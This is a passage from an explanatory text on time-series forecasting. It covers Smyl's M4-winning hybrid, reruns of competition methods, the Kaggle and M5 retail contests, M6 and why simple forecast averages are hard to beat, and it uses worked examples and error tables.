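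The network receives a window of recent values, which must cover at least one full seasonal cycle if the series is seasonal. Smyl divides the values by the latest level and by their seasonal indices, then takes logarithms. If the last three seasonally adjusted values are 90, 95 and 100 and the latest level is 100, the network receives the logarithms of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, which are about −0.105, −0.051 and 0. A series with values of 9,000, 9,500 and 10,000 and a latest level of 10,000 gives the same inputs, so the network can apply what it learned from one series to the other. The network also receives the category of the series, such as finance or demography.

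The network returns one number for each step of the horizon, and the forecast reverses the scaling:

ŷ at T + k = exp(output for step k) × ℓ × (seasonal index for that period)

If the outputs for three steps are 0.04, 0.07 and 0.09, the seasonally adjusted forecasts are 104.1, 107.3 and 109.4. If the first period's seasonal index is 1.2, the final forecast for that period is 124.9. Outputs of zero would give a flat SES forecast with a seasonal pattern. In this example the growth fades, as it does in Damped, but the network can produce a trend of any shape. Damped must estimate its damping factor from a single series, which may contain only 13 yearly observations, while the network can learn from M4's 23,000 yearly series how growth usually continues.

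In each pass through the training data, the program recalculates the levels and seasonal indices of every series, makes forecasts at points within the history, and compares them with the values that followed. It then adjusts the network's weights, which all series in the model share, together with each series' own smoothing parameters to reduce the error. The program therefore learns the seasonal adjustment from its forecast errors, which conventional methods can't do because they adjust the data before forecasting.

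Smyl changed the loss that the program minimises in two ways. Working with logarithms made the forecasts too high on average, so he penalised high forecasts slightly more than low ones. With his setting of 0.45 for quarterly series, a forecast that is 10 too high adds 5.5 to the loss, and one that is 10 too low adds 4.5. He also added a penalty for abrupt changes in the growth of the level. This made the level smoother, so the network fitted the trend instead of leftover seasonal patterns. He thinks the entry might not have won without this penalty.

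The submitted forecasts were averages at several stages. Training starts from random weights, so Smyl trained the system six to nine times and averaged the results, and within each run he averaged the forecasts from the last few passes. For monthly and quarterly data, he split the series in half and trained a separate model on each half. For the other data, he used what he calls an "ensemble of specialists":

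1. Create several models and give each one a random share of the series.
2. Train every model on its share, then measure its error on all the series.
3. Reassign each series to the models that forecast it best.
4. Repeat the training and reassignment until errors on held-back values start to rise, then average the forecasts of each series' best models.

Smyl combined so many ideas that the win doesn't show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the smoothing mattered for seasonal data. Before M4, Smyl had built neural networks without it for the M3 series, and they beat the classical methods on yearly data but not on monthly data. The specialists improved accuracy on M3's monthly series by about 3%, but that gain varied with the data and the models.

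The hybrid was also less accurate on M4's daily and weekly series than on the rest. Smyl had concentrated on yearly, quarterly and monthly data, which made up 95% of the competition. He later found that the smoothing parameters had been changing too slowly during training. Tripling their learning rate brought the daily and weekly results up to the level of the best benchmarks.

### Each competition's best method on the others' data

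A method may win a competition because it suits that competition's data. Makridakis and colleagues tested this by running seasonally adjusted SES from M1, Theta from M3 and FFORMA from M4 on the data from all three competitions. They used FFORMA, the weighted average that came second in M4, because they had no R code for the winner, Smyl's hybrid. They also ran ETS, Auto-ARIMA, a simple average of those two, and two naive forecasts.

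| Method | M1 MAPE | M3 MAPE | M4 MAPE | M1 sMAPE | M3 sMAPE | M4 sMAPE | M1 MASE | M3 MASE | M4 MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 15.9 | 18.4 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| ETS and ARIMA average | 17.4 | 18.7 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 1.32 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| ETS | 17.7 | 18.7 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 18.9 | 19.8 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
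| Theta | 20.3 | 17.9 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| SES, adjusted data | 17.0 | 19.2 | 15.2 | 15.4 | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
| Naive2 | 17.7 | 22.3 | 16.0 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 13.5 | 1.52 | 1.40 | 1.44 |
| Naive | 21.9 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 16.6 | 14.7 | 1.79 | 1.50 | 1.70 |

Theta's win was partly specific to M3. It has the lowest MAPE of all the methods on the M3 data, including FFORMA. On the M1 data it is less accurate than Naive2 by both percentage measures, with an sMAPE of 16.8% against 16.6% and a MAPE of 20.3% against 17.7%. Its MASE on M1 is still better than Naive2's.

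Makridakis and colleagues describe Theta as less competitive on M4 than on M3. Its MASE on M4 is indeed higher than that of ETS and Auto-ARIMA, but its sMAPE is still the lowest of the methods in the table that don't average several forecasts. The M3 organisers favoured sMAPE, which was to Theta's advantage.

These M4 figures also differ from the official ones because the rerun averaged over all individual forecasts, while the official scores give each series equal weight. Monthly series therefore make up about 68% of the rerun's average instead of 48%, and yearly series 11% instead of 23%. Theta's advantage in sMAPE is largest on yearly data, so this weighting probably makes Theta look worse. The OWA calculated from the rerun's rounded averages is 0.90 for Auto-ARIMA and 0.91 for Theta, which reverses their official order.

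In the rerun by Makridakis and colleagues, Auto-ARIMA beats ETS on all three measures on the M4 data but loses on all three on the M1 and M3 data. This is more modest progress than they describe in the text, where they write that ARIMA models improved considerably in M3 and M4 and overtook exponential smoothing. The old finding that smoothing beats ARIMA still holds on the older data, even with a modern selection algorithm.

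Accuracy has improved modestly since M1. Depending on the dataset, FFORMA's sMAPE is 6% to 9% lower than that of seasonally adjusted SES, and its MASE is 12% to 17% lower. The M4 comparison is the most reliable because competitors submitted their forecasts before the organisers released the actual values, whereas the M1 and M3 values had been public for years when researchers developed FFORMA, ETS and the current Auto-ARIMA.

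Prediction intervals had more room for improvement than point forecasts. A 95% interval should contain the actual value 95% of the time, but the automatic ETS and ARIMA intervals for the M1 and M3 data never exceeded that rate and fell as low as 76.8%. ARIMA's intervals were particularly poor. The standard formulas assume that the chosen model is correct and that errors are normally distributed, and they usually ignore errors in the estimated parameters. FFORMA's intervals contained 94.5% of the actual values on average.

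The rerun left out Damped and Comb, so it can't show whether they are more reliable than Theta across datasets. Gardner and McKenzie reported an average error of 16.2% for Damped on M1. If both studies averaged errors in the same way, only FFORMA would have a lower error in the table's first column. Comb's sMAPE was half a percentage point higher than Theta's in M3, and their OWAs were nearly equal in M4.

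## On what kinds of data did the benchmarks fall behind?

M1 to M4 mostly used yearly, quarterly and monthly series with no known connection to each other. A supermarket chain, by contrast, needs daily forecasts for thousands of products in every store, and it already knows next week's prices and promotions. On data like these, the best machine learning entries beat the statistical benchmarks by much more than in M4, but most entrants still did worse than automatic exponential smoothing.

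### Learning across series

Damped, Comb, Theta and Auto-ARIMA fit each series separately, whereas a global model fits one set of parameters to many series, which forecasters call cross-learning.

The advantage is clearest with price cuts. If a shop has discounted a shampoo only once, the shampoo's sales history can't show whether that week's high sales came from the discount or from chance. But a chain that discounts each of its 3,000 products twice a year has data on 6,000 price cuts from that year. A global model can estimate their usual effect and apply it to a product that has never been discounted. Versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing can also take prices or promotions as inputs, but they estimate the effects from one series at a time.

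Smyl's hybrid shared information across unrelated series in M4. Retail series have more information to share because they cover the same dates, so a holiday affects all of them at once.

Two other features of retail data cause trouble for the classical methods. Many products sell on only a few days, and trend and seasonality are hard to detect in a series such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 2. If a product has never sold on a Tuesday, its seasonal index for Tuesday is zero, and seasonal adjustment would have to divide by zero. Daily series that cover several years have weekly and yearly cycles, as well as holidays that change date, but Comb and Theta handle only one fixed cycle.

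### Six contests on Kaggle

Kaggle is a website where companies post data and offer prizes for the best predictions. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) reviewed six of its forecasting contests that ended before M5.

| Contest | Series | What entrants forecast | Winner's main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Store Sales (2014) | 3,331 weekly | Sales by store and department | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and other statistical methods |
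| Walmart Stormy Weather (2015) | 255 daily | Units of each product and store around storms | Smooth curves and linear regression |
| Rossmann (2015) | 1,115 daily | Sales by store | Boosted trees |
| Wikipedia (2017) | About 145,000 daily | Page views | Neural networks |
| Corporación Favorita (2018) | About 210,000 daily | Units of each product and store | Boosted trees and neural networks |
| Recruit Restaurant (2018) | 821 daily | Restaurant visits | Boosted trees and neural networks |

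For each contest, Bojer and Meldgaard compared the winner with the better of the naive and seasonal naive forecasts. That forecast's error was 36% to 42% higher than the winner's in four contests, and more than twice as high in Rossmann and Corporación Favorita. The contests used different error measures, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable.

The review has no results for Theta or exponential smoothing, because those methods need series without gaps. So it doesn't directly show how far the classical benchmarks fell behind, but some of the entries give an idea.

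Classical methods won the Walmart Store Sales competition. The winner first removed noise from each series using patterns shared by the same department across stores. One of the winner's models applied exponential smoothing to the result and would have come first by itself. The third-placed entry was even simpler, and was only 4% worse than the winner. It took a weighted average of the two closest weeks a year earlier and adjusted it for growth and warm days. All of the top eight entries shifted the data so that holidays fell in the same week each year.

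In the Rossmann competition, the best entry built on ARIMA and exponential smoothing came 26th, even though it used boosted trees to correct those models' errors. The winner beat it by 11%, and beat a much simpler forecast, the median of past sales for the same store, weekday, year and promotion status, by 31%. The naive forecasts were much further behind the winner, so replacing them with these medians would close most of the gap.

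Classical methods stayed closer to the winners in two of the later contests. A mixture of medians and Kalman filters came eighth in the Wikipedia contest, about 6% behind the winner. Kalman filters update an estimate of a series' current state with each observation. In the Recruit Restaurant contest, a Kalman filter came 33rd but was only 2.4% behind the winner.

Bojer and Meldgaard think machine learning won the last four contests because the data contained many zeros and useful outside information. Promotions, holidays and restaurant reservations, which a business knows in advance, usually improved the forecasts. Weather and economic indicators helped little, even though entrants had the actual values rather than forecasts.

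The timing of the contests complicates this explanation. XGBoost, the first successful program for boosted trees, came out after the first Walmart contest, so classical methods might not win that contest today. Many of the top 25 entrants in each contest also never described their methods.

### How gradient-boosted trees forecast

Gradient-boosted trees build a forecast from many small corrections. Each correction comes from a decision tree, which groups days by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the product is on promotion. Suppose a product sells 16 units on promotion days, which are a quarter of all days, and 8 on other days, for an average of 10. The program starts by forecasting 10 for every day, so its errors are +6 and −2. The first tree separates the two kinds of day, and the program adds a fraction of each group's average error to that group's forecast. If the fraction is half,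 the forecasts become 13 and 9. The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors and may split the days by something else, such as the weekday or last week's average sales. After hundreds of trees, the model can represent combinations, such as promotions that work better at weekends. The same trees can forecast sales of thousands of products. Their main weakness is trend, because every correction is an average of past errors, so the forecasts can't rise far above the highest sales in the training data. The winner of the Rossmann competition added a separate trend adjustment to deal with this.

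### M5's data and benchmarks

M5 also ran on Kaggle, in 2020. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the data as more than five years of daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, with one series for each product in each store, or 30,490 in all. Adding these up by product, department, category, store and state brings the number of series to 42,840, at 12 levels, the highest of which is total sales. Entrants forecast the next 28 days. They also had prices, a calendar of holidays and events, and the days on which stores accepted federal food benefits, which the organisers treated as promotions.

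For each series, M5's error measure divides the mean squared forecast error by the mean squared error of one-step naive forecasts over the series' history, then takes the square root. It averages the results with weights based on recent dollar sales. All 12 aggregation levels count equally, so the single series of total sales has as much weight as all 30,490 product-store series together.

The organisers chose squared errors because absolute errors reward forecasts of zero. Suppose a product sells nothing on seven days out of ten, one unit on two days and two units on one. Its average sales are 0.4 units a day. A constant forecast of zero has a mean absolute error of 0.40, compared with 0.56 for a forecast of 0.4, but a shop that relied on it would never restock. The forecast of 0.4 has the lower mean squared error, at 0.44 compared with 0.60.

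M5 had 24 benchmarks. Some worked bottom-up, forecasting sales of each product in each store and adding up the results. Others worked top-down, forecasting total sales and dividing the forecast according to each series' share of sales over the last 28 days.

| Type | Benchmarks and their errors |
|---|---|
| Naive | Naive 1.752; seasonal naive 0.847 |
| Simple smoothing | SES 0.969; moving average 0.956 |
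| Methods for series with many zeros | Croston 0.957; optimised Croston 0.958; Syntetos-Boylan 0.957; Teunter-Syntetos-Babai 0.961; ADIDA 0.955; iMAPA 0.960 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | **Bottom-up 0.671**; top-down 0.720; top-down with promotions and events 0.679 |
| Auto-ARIMA | Bottom-up 0.908; top-down 0.796; top-down with promotions and events 0.691 |
| Averages | Smoothing and ARIMA, bottom-up 0.723; smoothing and ARIMA, top-down 0.745; bottom-up and top-down smoothing 0.682; two neural networks 0.953 |
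| Machine learning | Neural network 0.977; global neural network 0.961; random forest 1.010; global random forest 1.065 |

Of the four classical benchmarks, only Auto-ARIMA took part. The strongest benchmark was automatic exponential smoothing, run bottom-up.

The specialised methods for series with zeros barely improved on SES. Croston's method, the standard one, separately smooths the size of each sale and the gap between sales. If a product sells three units every five days, the forecast is 0.6 units for every day of the week, so it misses the weekly pattern.

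The next table gives errors at six of the 12 levels, along with those of the winning entry.

| Level | Series | Auto-ARIMA, bottom-up | Exponential smoothing, bottom-up | Winner | Winner's gain over smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 0.829 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| Department | 7 | 0.905 | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34% |
| Store | 10 | 0.870 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Store and department | 70 | 0.938 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
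| Product | 3,049 | 1.048 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Product and store | 30,490 | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |
| All 12 levels | 42,840 | 0.908 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% |

Auto-ARIMA and exponential smoothing are almost equally accurate for a single product in a single store, but Auto-ARIMA's error for total sales is about twice as large. Small errors shared by all the forecasts can cause such a difference. Suppose each of 1,000 products sells 0.3 units more on Saturdays, with random variation of about one unit. A forecast that misses the Saturday rise is hardly worse for one product. Across all 1,000, however, the missed rise adds up to 300 units, while the random variation, if independent across products, mostly cancels out to about 32. Auto-ARIMA probably missed the weekly pattern in many individual series.

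### Most M5 teams lost to exponential smoothing

The winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of bottom-up exponential smoothing. All of the top 50 teams beat this benchmark by more than 14%, and five of them by more than 20%. The winners of M3 and M4 had beaten their benchmarks by less than 10%.

Yet only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat this benchmark, while 35.8% beat the seasonal naive forecast and 48.4% beat the naive forecast. More than half the teams therefore did worse than they would have by repeating the last day's sales.

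Some of these entries were hardly serious attempts. Most teams submitted only once, and 2,939 submitted nothing after the organisers released the final four weeks of history. But even if all 415 teams that beat the benchmark were among the other 2,568, they would make up only 16% of that group. Teams also had difficulty choosing between their submissions. If every team had picked its best one, 672 would have beaten the benchmark. Few teams revealed their methods, so these shares are better evidence of how hard it is to use machine learning well than of how any particular algorithm performs.

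The winner, YeonJun Im, was an undergraduate with little forecasting experience. Im trained 220 boosted-tree models on data from different stores, categories and departments, and averaged six of them to forecast each series. Most of the other leading entries whose methods are known also used boosted trees, but the third-place team averaged 43 neural networks. According to Makridakis and colleagues, essentially all of the top 50 entries used models trained on multiple series.

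Learning across series may not have produced the whole 22%, because the winner also used prices and events and averaged several models. Two of the organisers' machine learning benchmarks learned across all the products but received little more than the last 14 days of sales, and both did worse than the seasonal naive forecast. Learning across series reduced the neural network's error only from 0.977 to 0.961, and it increased the random forest's. Outside information also had a limited effect by itself. Adding promotions and events to top-down exponential smoothing cut the overall error by 6%. It cut the error for total sales by 25% but made no real difference to individual products.

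The best entries also improved most at the higher levels. The top 50 improved on exponential smoothing by an average of 40% for total sales but by only about 3% at the three product levels. The runner-up was slightly worse than exponential smoothing at the product level, with an error of 1.023 against 1.012. A retailer planning total deliveries to a store would therefore gain much more than one deciding how many bottles of a shampoo to stock.

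M5 covers ten stores of one American retailer. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021), in *The future of forecasting competitions*, warn that M5's results may not apply to a Chinese grocer, a fashion chain or an online shop. Boosted trees also did well in the Kaggle contests on data from German drugstores, Ecuadorian supermarkets and Japanese restaurants, which is some evidence that the results hold more widely.

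### M6 and the financial markets

Every four weeks for a year, teams in M6 forecast how the returns of the 100 stocks and funds would rank. For each asset they gave five probabilities, one for each fifth of the ranking, from the worst 20 returns to the best 20. They also chose how much to invest in each asset.

Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, describe a benchmark that assumes no knowledge of the assets. It gives every asset a probability of 0.2 for each fifth and invests the same amount in all 100. The organisers scored investments by their return divided by its volatility, and forecasts by the ranked probability score:

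RPS = (1/5) × Σ (cumulative outcome − cumulative forecast)²

The sum runs over the five fifths, and lower is better. The benchmark's cumulative probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If an asset finishes in the top fifth, the cumulative outcome is 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the score is (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.64 + 0)/5 = 0.24. The score is 0.12 for an asset in the second or fourth fifth and 0.08 for one in the middle. Each fifth always contains 20 assets, so the benchmark always averages 0.16. A team that put all its probability on a randomly chosen fifth would do much worse, averaging 0.32.

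| Result among the 163 teams that competed from the start | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the benchmark in forecasting | 38 | 23.3% |
| Beat it in risk-adjusted returns | 47 | 28.8% |
| Beat it in both | 11 | 6.7% |

If success at forecasting were unrelated to success at investing, we would expect about 11 teams (38 × 47 / 163) to beat the benchmark in both, and 11 did. The organisers also found almost no correlation between the two scores (0.04). The 11 teams' forecasts were at most 2.2% better than the benchmark. About 25 of the 163 teams submitted equal probabilities, as the benchmark did.

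High returns over one year are weak evidence of skill. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) shows that a team with no ability to beat the market can improve its chance of coming first by choosing investments based on the current ranking. The portfolio most likely to win may not have the highest expected return.

A smoothing method would be the wrong benchmark for M6 because it forecasts the future value of one series, while M6 entrants had to forecast how the returns of 100 assets would compare. The naive forecast, which is hard to beat on share prices, predicts a return of zero for every asset, so it can't rank them. Equal probabilities likewise favour no asset, and they fit the format M6 required. Holt smoothing would produce a ranking, but only by assuming that the assets with the steepest recent rises will keep rising.

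Smoothing can still help by estimating an asset's volatility, which tends to persist. Makridakis and colleagues describe applying it to squared daily returns for this purpose. A quiet bond fund, for example, seldom has one of the best or worst returns. Suppose its true probabilities of finishing in each fifth of the ranking are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Forecasting those probabilities gives an expected score of 0.120, compared with 0.128 for equal probabilities (lower is better). A team could therefore beat the benchmark slightly without predicting which assets would rise.

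## Why is a simple average of methods so hard to beat?

In M4, the average sMAPE was 13.09% for SES, 13.77% for Holt and 12.66% for Damped. Comb, the equal-weight average of their forecasts, scored 12.55%, lower than any of the three. *Framework for Comparing Accuracy of Time-Series Forecasting Methods* (Sekitani and Murakami, 2022) lists the M4 scores by type of series.

| Series | SES | Holt | Damped | Comb |
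|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 16.40% | 16.35% | 15.20% | 14.85% |
| Quarterly | 10.60% | 10.91% | 10.24% | 10.18% |
| Monthly | 13.62% | 14.81% | 13.47% | 13.43% |
| Weekly | 9.01% | 9.71% | 8.87% | 8.94% |
| Daily | 3.05% | 3.07% | 3.06% | 2.98% |
| Hourly | 18.09% | 29.25% | 19.27% | 22.05% |

Comb's overall lead over Damped is less than 1%, and about three quarters of it comes from the yearly series. Comb is slightly worse than Damped on weekly data, and worse than both SES and Damped on hourly data because Holt's forecasts there are so poor. A short calculation shows when averaging should help.

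### How averaging reduces error

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the result could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. Their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a correlation of ρ. If the first forecast gets a weight of w and the second 1 − w, the combined error is the same weighted average of the two errors, so its variance is

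w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

For n equally good forecasts with equal weights and the same correlation between every pair, this becomes

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

We can think of each method's forecast error as having two parts. All the methods share one part, such as the effect of a recession that begins after the forecast origin, and averaging can't reduce it. The other part is particular to each method, and averaging n methods divides its variance by n.

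With three forecasts and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the error variance of the average is 0.8 + 0.2/3 = 0.867 times that of a single forecast. The square root is 0.93, so the root mean squared error falls by about 7%. The table gives the reduction in other cases.

| Correlation between errors | 2 methods | 3 methods | 10 methods | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 42% | 68% | 100% |
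| 0.5 | 13% | 18% | 26% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Averaging three methods achieves two thirds of the possible reduction in variance, whatever the correlation. Similarly, *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) cites a 1978 study of human forecasters, by Libby and Blashfield, in which most of the improvement came from the first two or three forecasts.

Less similar methods should therefore gain more from averaging, but Comb's members are all forms of exponential smoothing. Sekitani and Murakami also averaged three methods of different types: Theta, Auto-ARIMA and a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. On M4's yearly series, this average had an sMAPE of 13.32%, 7% lower than its best member's, whereas Comb was only 2% better than Damped. They apparently chose the three methods for their accuracy on the same M4 data, so the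 result probably overstates how accurate this combination is in general.

### When the average loses

The calculation so far assumed equally good methods. Suppose instead that the error variances are 1 and 1.44, so that the second method's typical error is 20% larger. With equal weights, the variance of the average is

(1 + 1.44 + 2 × ρ × 1.2)/4 = 0.61 + 0.6ρ

When the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of their average is 0.91, lower than that of either method. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 1.09, higher than the better method's variance of 1. The average and the better method are equally accurate at a correlation of 0.65.

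The more correlated two methods' errors are, the closer the methods must be in accuracy for their average to beat the better one. At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker method's typical error can be up to 30% larger than the better one's. The limit falls to 11% at 0.8 and about 3% at 0.95. Holt's hourly sMAPE in M4 was 62% higher than that of SES, so Comb's failure on those series is unsurprising. Averaging also weakens the forecast of a method that happens to have the right model for the data, and Auto-ARIMA beat a combination in a 2026 simulation.

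Even when forecasts are biased, the absolute error of their average is never larger than the mean of their absolute errors, because absolute error is a convex function of the forecast. The two are equal if all the forecasts are on the same side of the actual value. If some are too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel, and the average has a smaller error than that mean.

The invented shop shows both cases. In the first quarter of year 4, SES, Holt and Damped were too low by 5, 0 and 1. The average of their forecasts was too low by 2, the same as their mean absolute error. In the third quarter, SES was 9 too low, Holt was 4 too high and Damped was 1 too high. Their mean absolute error was 4.7, but the average of their forecasts was only 1.3 too low.

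The guarantee is that the average's error will be no larger than the mean error of its members, which is the error a forecaster would expect from picking one at random. The best member can still have a smaller error. Over the four quarters, Comb's average error was 2, below the members' mean of 3.4 but above Damped's 1.

The guarantee also holds for MASE, which divides absolute errors by a constant for each series. It doesn't strictly hold for sMAPE, because the forecast also appears in the denominator. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 200 and 400 have sMAPEs of 67% and 120%, which average 93%, but the average forecast of 300 has an sMAPE of 100%. This only matters when forecasts are much too high.

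### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights ignore any difference in quality between methods, so it seems easy to improve on them. The weight that minimises the variance in Bates and Granger's formula is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The next table continues the example with variances of 1 and 1.44. "Inverse variance" means each method's weight is proportional to one over its error variance, ignoring the correlation, so the better method gets 59% of the weight.

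| Correlation | Equal weights | Inverse variance | Best weights | Best weight on the better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.910 | 0.880 | 0.871 | 68% |
| 0.8 | 1.090 | 1.055 | 0.997 | 92% |
| 0.95 | 1.180 | 1.142 | 0.878 | 188% |

In theory, the best weights for combining forecasts can't do worse than equal weights or any of the methods alone. But forecasters have to estimate those weights from past errors, and the estimated weights often do worse than a simple average. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, after finding it in their forecasts of economic growth in several countries.

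Clemen's review, with a bibliography of over 200 items, had already concluded that combining forecasts improves accuracy and that simple ways of combining them often work about as well as complex ones. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reached the same conclusion after reviewing more than fifty years of work. It cites a study in which Gastinger and colleagues tested many ways of combining forecasts on data from several sources. The best method differed by source, but simple averages gave the largest gains overall.

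### The cost of estimating weights

The usual explanation is that estimated weights contain errors of their own. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out their effect. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, it adds this term to the variance of the combination:

(variance of the estimated weight) × (variance of the difference between the forecasts)

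At a correlation of 0.5, the best weights reduce the variance by only 0.039, from 0.910 with equal weights to 0.871. Because the difference between the two forecasts has a variance of 1.24, estimation error cancels this gain once the weight's standard error reaches 0.18, which is also the distance between the best weight, 0.68, and one half.

If past errors are independent and their pattern never changes, estimating the weights by regression on T past errors adds roughly 0.87/T to the variance. With 10 past errors, the total variance is 0.96, which is worse than with equal weights. Regression matches equal weights at about 22 past errors, and with 100 its total variance is 0.88. Some of M4's yearly series have only 13 observations.

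More methods make this harder, because each needs its own weight. Estimating eight weights from 22 past errors would raise the variance by about a third. Long horizons also reduce the evidence. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) points out that a forecaster who looks H periods ahead must wait H periods to learn each error. Five years of monthly data contain only three 18-month periods that don't overlap.

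High correlations cause the most trouble. At 0.95, the best weights are 188% on the better method and −88% on the other, which amounts to using the weaker forecast to correct the better one. A short history can easily produce an estimate of 0.95 when the true correlation is 0.8, and those weights then give a variance of 1.47, much worse than the 1.09 from equal weights.

Forecasters normally estimate the weights and the forecasts from the same data, so the two are correlated. Claeskens and colleagues show that this can bias the combination even when every forecast in it is unbiased. They conclude that a combination with estimated weights is not guaranteed to beat one with equal weights, or even the original forecasts.

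Smith and Wallis had reached similar conclusions from simulations in 2009. They expected a simple average to beat estimated weights when the best weights are nearly equal. For forecasters who still want to estimate weights, they recommended ignoring correlations and using only each method's past mean squared error. Newbold and Granger had given the same advice in 1974, and Winkler and Makridakis confirmed it on M1's data in 1983. In the table above, these inverse-variance weights achieve most of the possible gain at a correlation of 0.5, and they never become negative.

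Forecasters can also move the estimated weights partway towards equality. With 22 past errors in the same example, equal and estimated weights both give a variance of about 0.91. Weights halfway between them give about 0.89, because halving the distance from equal weights cuts the variance added by estimating the weights by three quarters. Wang and colleagues describe a more elaborate version by Diebold and Shin, which first drops some forecasts and then shrinks the remaining weights towards equality.

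### Is estimation error the whole explanation?

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if even perfect weights would gain little over equal weights. Graham Elliott showed in 2011 that this gain is often too small to make up for the error added by estimating the weights. According to *From Many Models, One* (2025), later work by Elliott and Liao found that the gain can be small even before accounting for estimation error, if forecast errors are related in the way that real data suggest. Both results fit the example, because the variance changes slowly near its minimum. Missing the best weight by 0.1 at a correlation of 0.5 raises the variance by only about 1.4%.

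A small difference is also hard to detect. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated a series for which the best weight on one of two models was 25%. They estimated the weights on the first half of each sample, then used the second half to test whether the estimated weights beat equal weights. In samples of under 1,000 observations, the test detected the difference less than half the time. Many studies that found no advantage for estimated weights may therefore have been too small to find one. This doesn't explain cases where the simple average is clearly better.

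Frazier and colleagues attribute the puzzle to the standard procedure of fitting each model separately and then estimating the weights. They prefer to choose the models' parameters and the weights together to minimise the combination's error. Applied to SES and Holt, this might select smoothing parameters that make each method worse alone but make their errors cancel better. They argue that this approach always beats equal weights except in trivial cases, and it removed the puzzle in their example with daily S&P 500 returns. That example had a long history, whereas a joint fit to a series of 13 observations would have to estimate every parameter from very little data. The result therefore gives little reason to replace Comb's equal weights on such short series.

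Another explanation is that the best weights change. In the earlier example, with a level of 100 and a trend of 5, SES forecasts 100 ten periods ahead and Holt forecasts 150. Weights learned during years of steady growth might give Holt 90%, for a combined forecast of 145, while equal weights give 125. If growth continues, the error is 5 with the learned weights and 25 with equal weights. If growth stops, the errors are 45 and 25. When the two outcomes are equally likely, the mean absolute error is 25 either way, but the mean squared error is 1,025 for the learned weights and 625 for equal weights. Equal weights avoid the largest error, as Theta does by halving the slope.

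Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that forecasters confuse two aims. Combining for adaptation means trying to match the best available method without knowing in advance which it is, while combining for improvement means trying to beat all of them. In the example, at a correlation of 0.8, even perfect weights reduce the variance only from 1 to 0.997, so the realistic aim is to identify the better method. At 0.5 they reduce it to 0.871, so combining can improve on the better method. A technique designed for one aim can do badly at the other. Qian and colleagues propose adding the simple average to the candidate forecasts, so the algorithm can rely on it when the data don't support anything better.

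Correcting for recent errors can also improve a simple average without changing its weights. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) adds half of the average's latest error to its next forecast. If the average predicted 100 and the actual value was 106, a next forecast of 108 becomes 111. This helps if errors tend to persist, as they would if all the methods were slow to adjust to the same rise. The paper describes one half as a reliable starting point for forecasts one period ahead. Longer horizons need their own correction factor, and last month's error may be a poor guide to the error 18 months from now.

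### FFORMA: learning weights from many series

Estimating the weights is a much smaller problem if thousands of series help to determine them. The runner-up in M4, feature-based forecast model averaging (FFORMA), takes this approach in two phases (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020, *FFORMA*).

The first phase is training:

1. Hold back the end of each series in a large collection.
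2. Run a set of standard methods on the earlier part and record how accurately each one forecasts the held-back values.
3. Describe the earlier part of each series by a list of features, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality.
4. Train a model to turn the features into a weight for each method, so as to minimise the average forecast error over the whole collection.

In the second phase, the program calculates the features of a new series, gets the weights from the trained model and uses them to average the methods' forecasts. Wang and colleagues count 42 features and nine methods, while the M4 organisers counted eight methods, seven of them statistical. The model consists of gradient-boosted trees, the technique that later dominated M5.

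The trees give each method a score. The program then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which produces positive weights that add up to 100%. Scores of 1, 0 and 0, for example, give weights of 58%, 21% and 21%. If the three methods forecast 110, 100 and 104, the combined forecast is 106.6, compared with 104.7 for a simple average. Equal scores give equal weights, so the model can also produce a simple average.

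FFORMA assumes that methods perform similarly on series with similar features, so it doesn't have to estimate a series' weights from that series' own few errors. If Damped usually forecasts strongly trending yearly series well, FFORMA will give Damped more weight for a new series of that kind, even one with only 13 observations. The assumption can fail when new series differ from the training collection, and a forecaster with only a handful of series can't train such a model on them alone.

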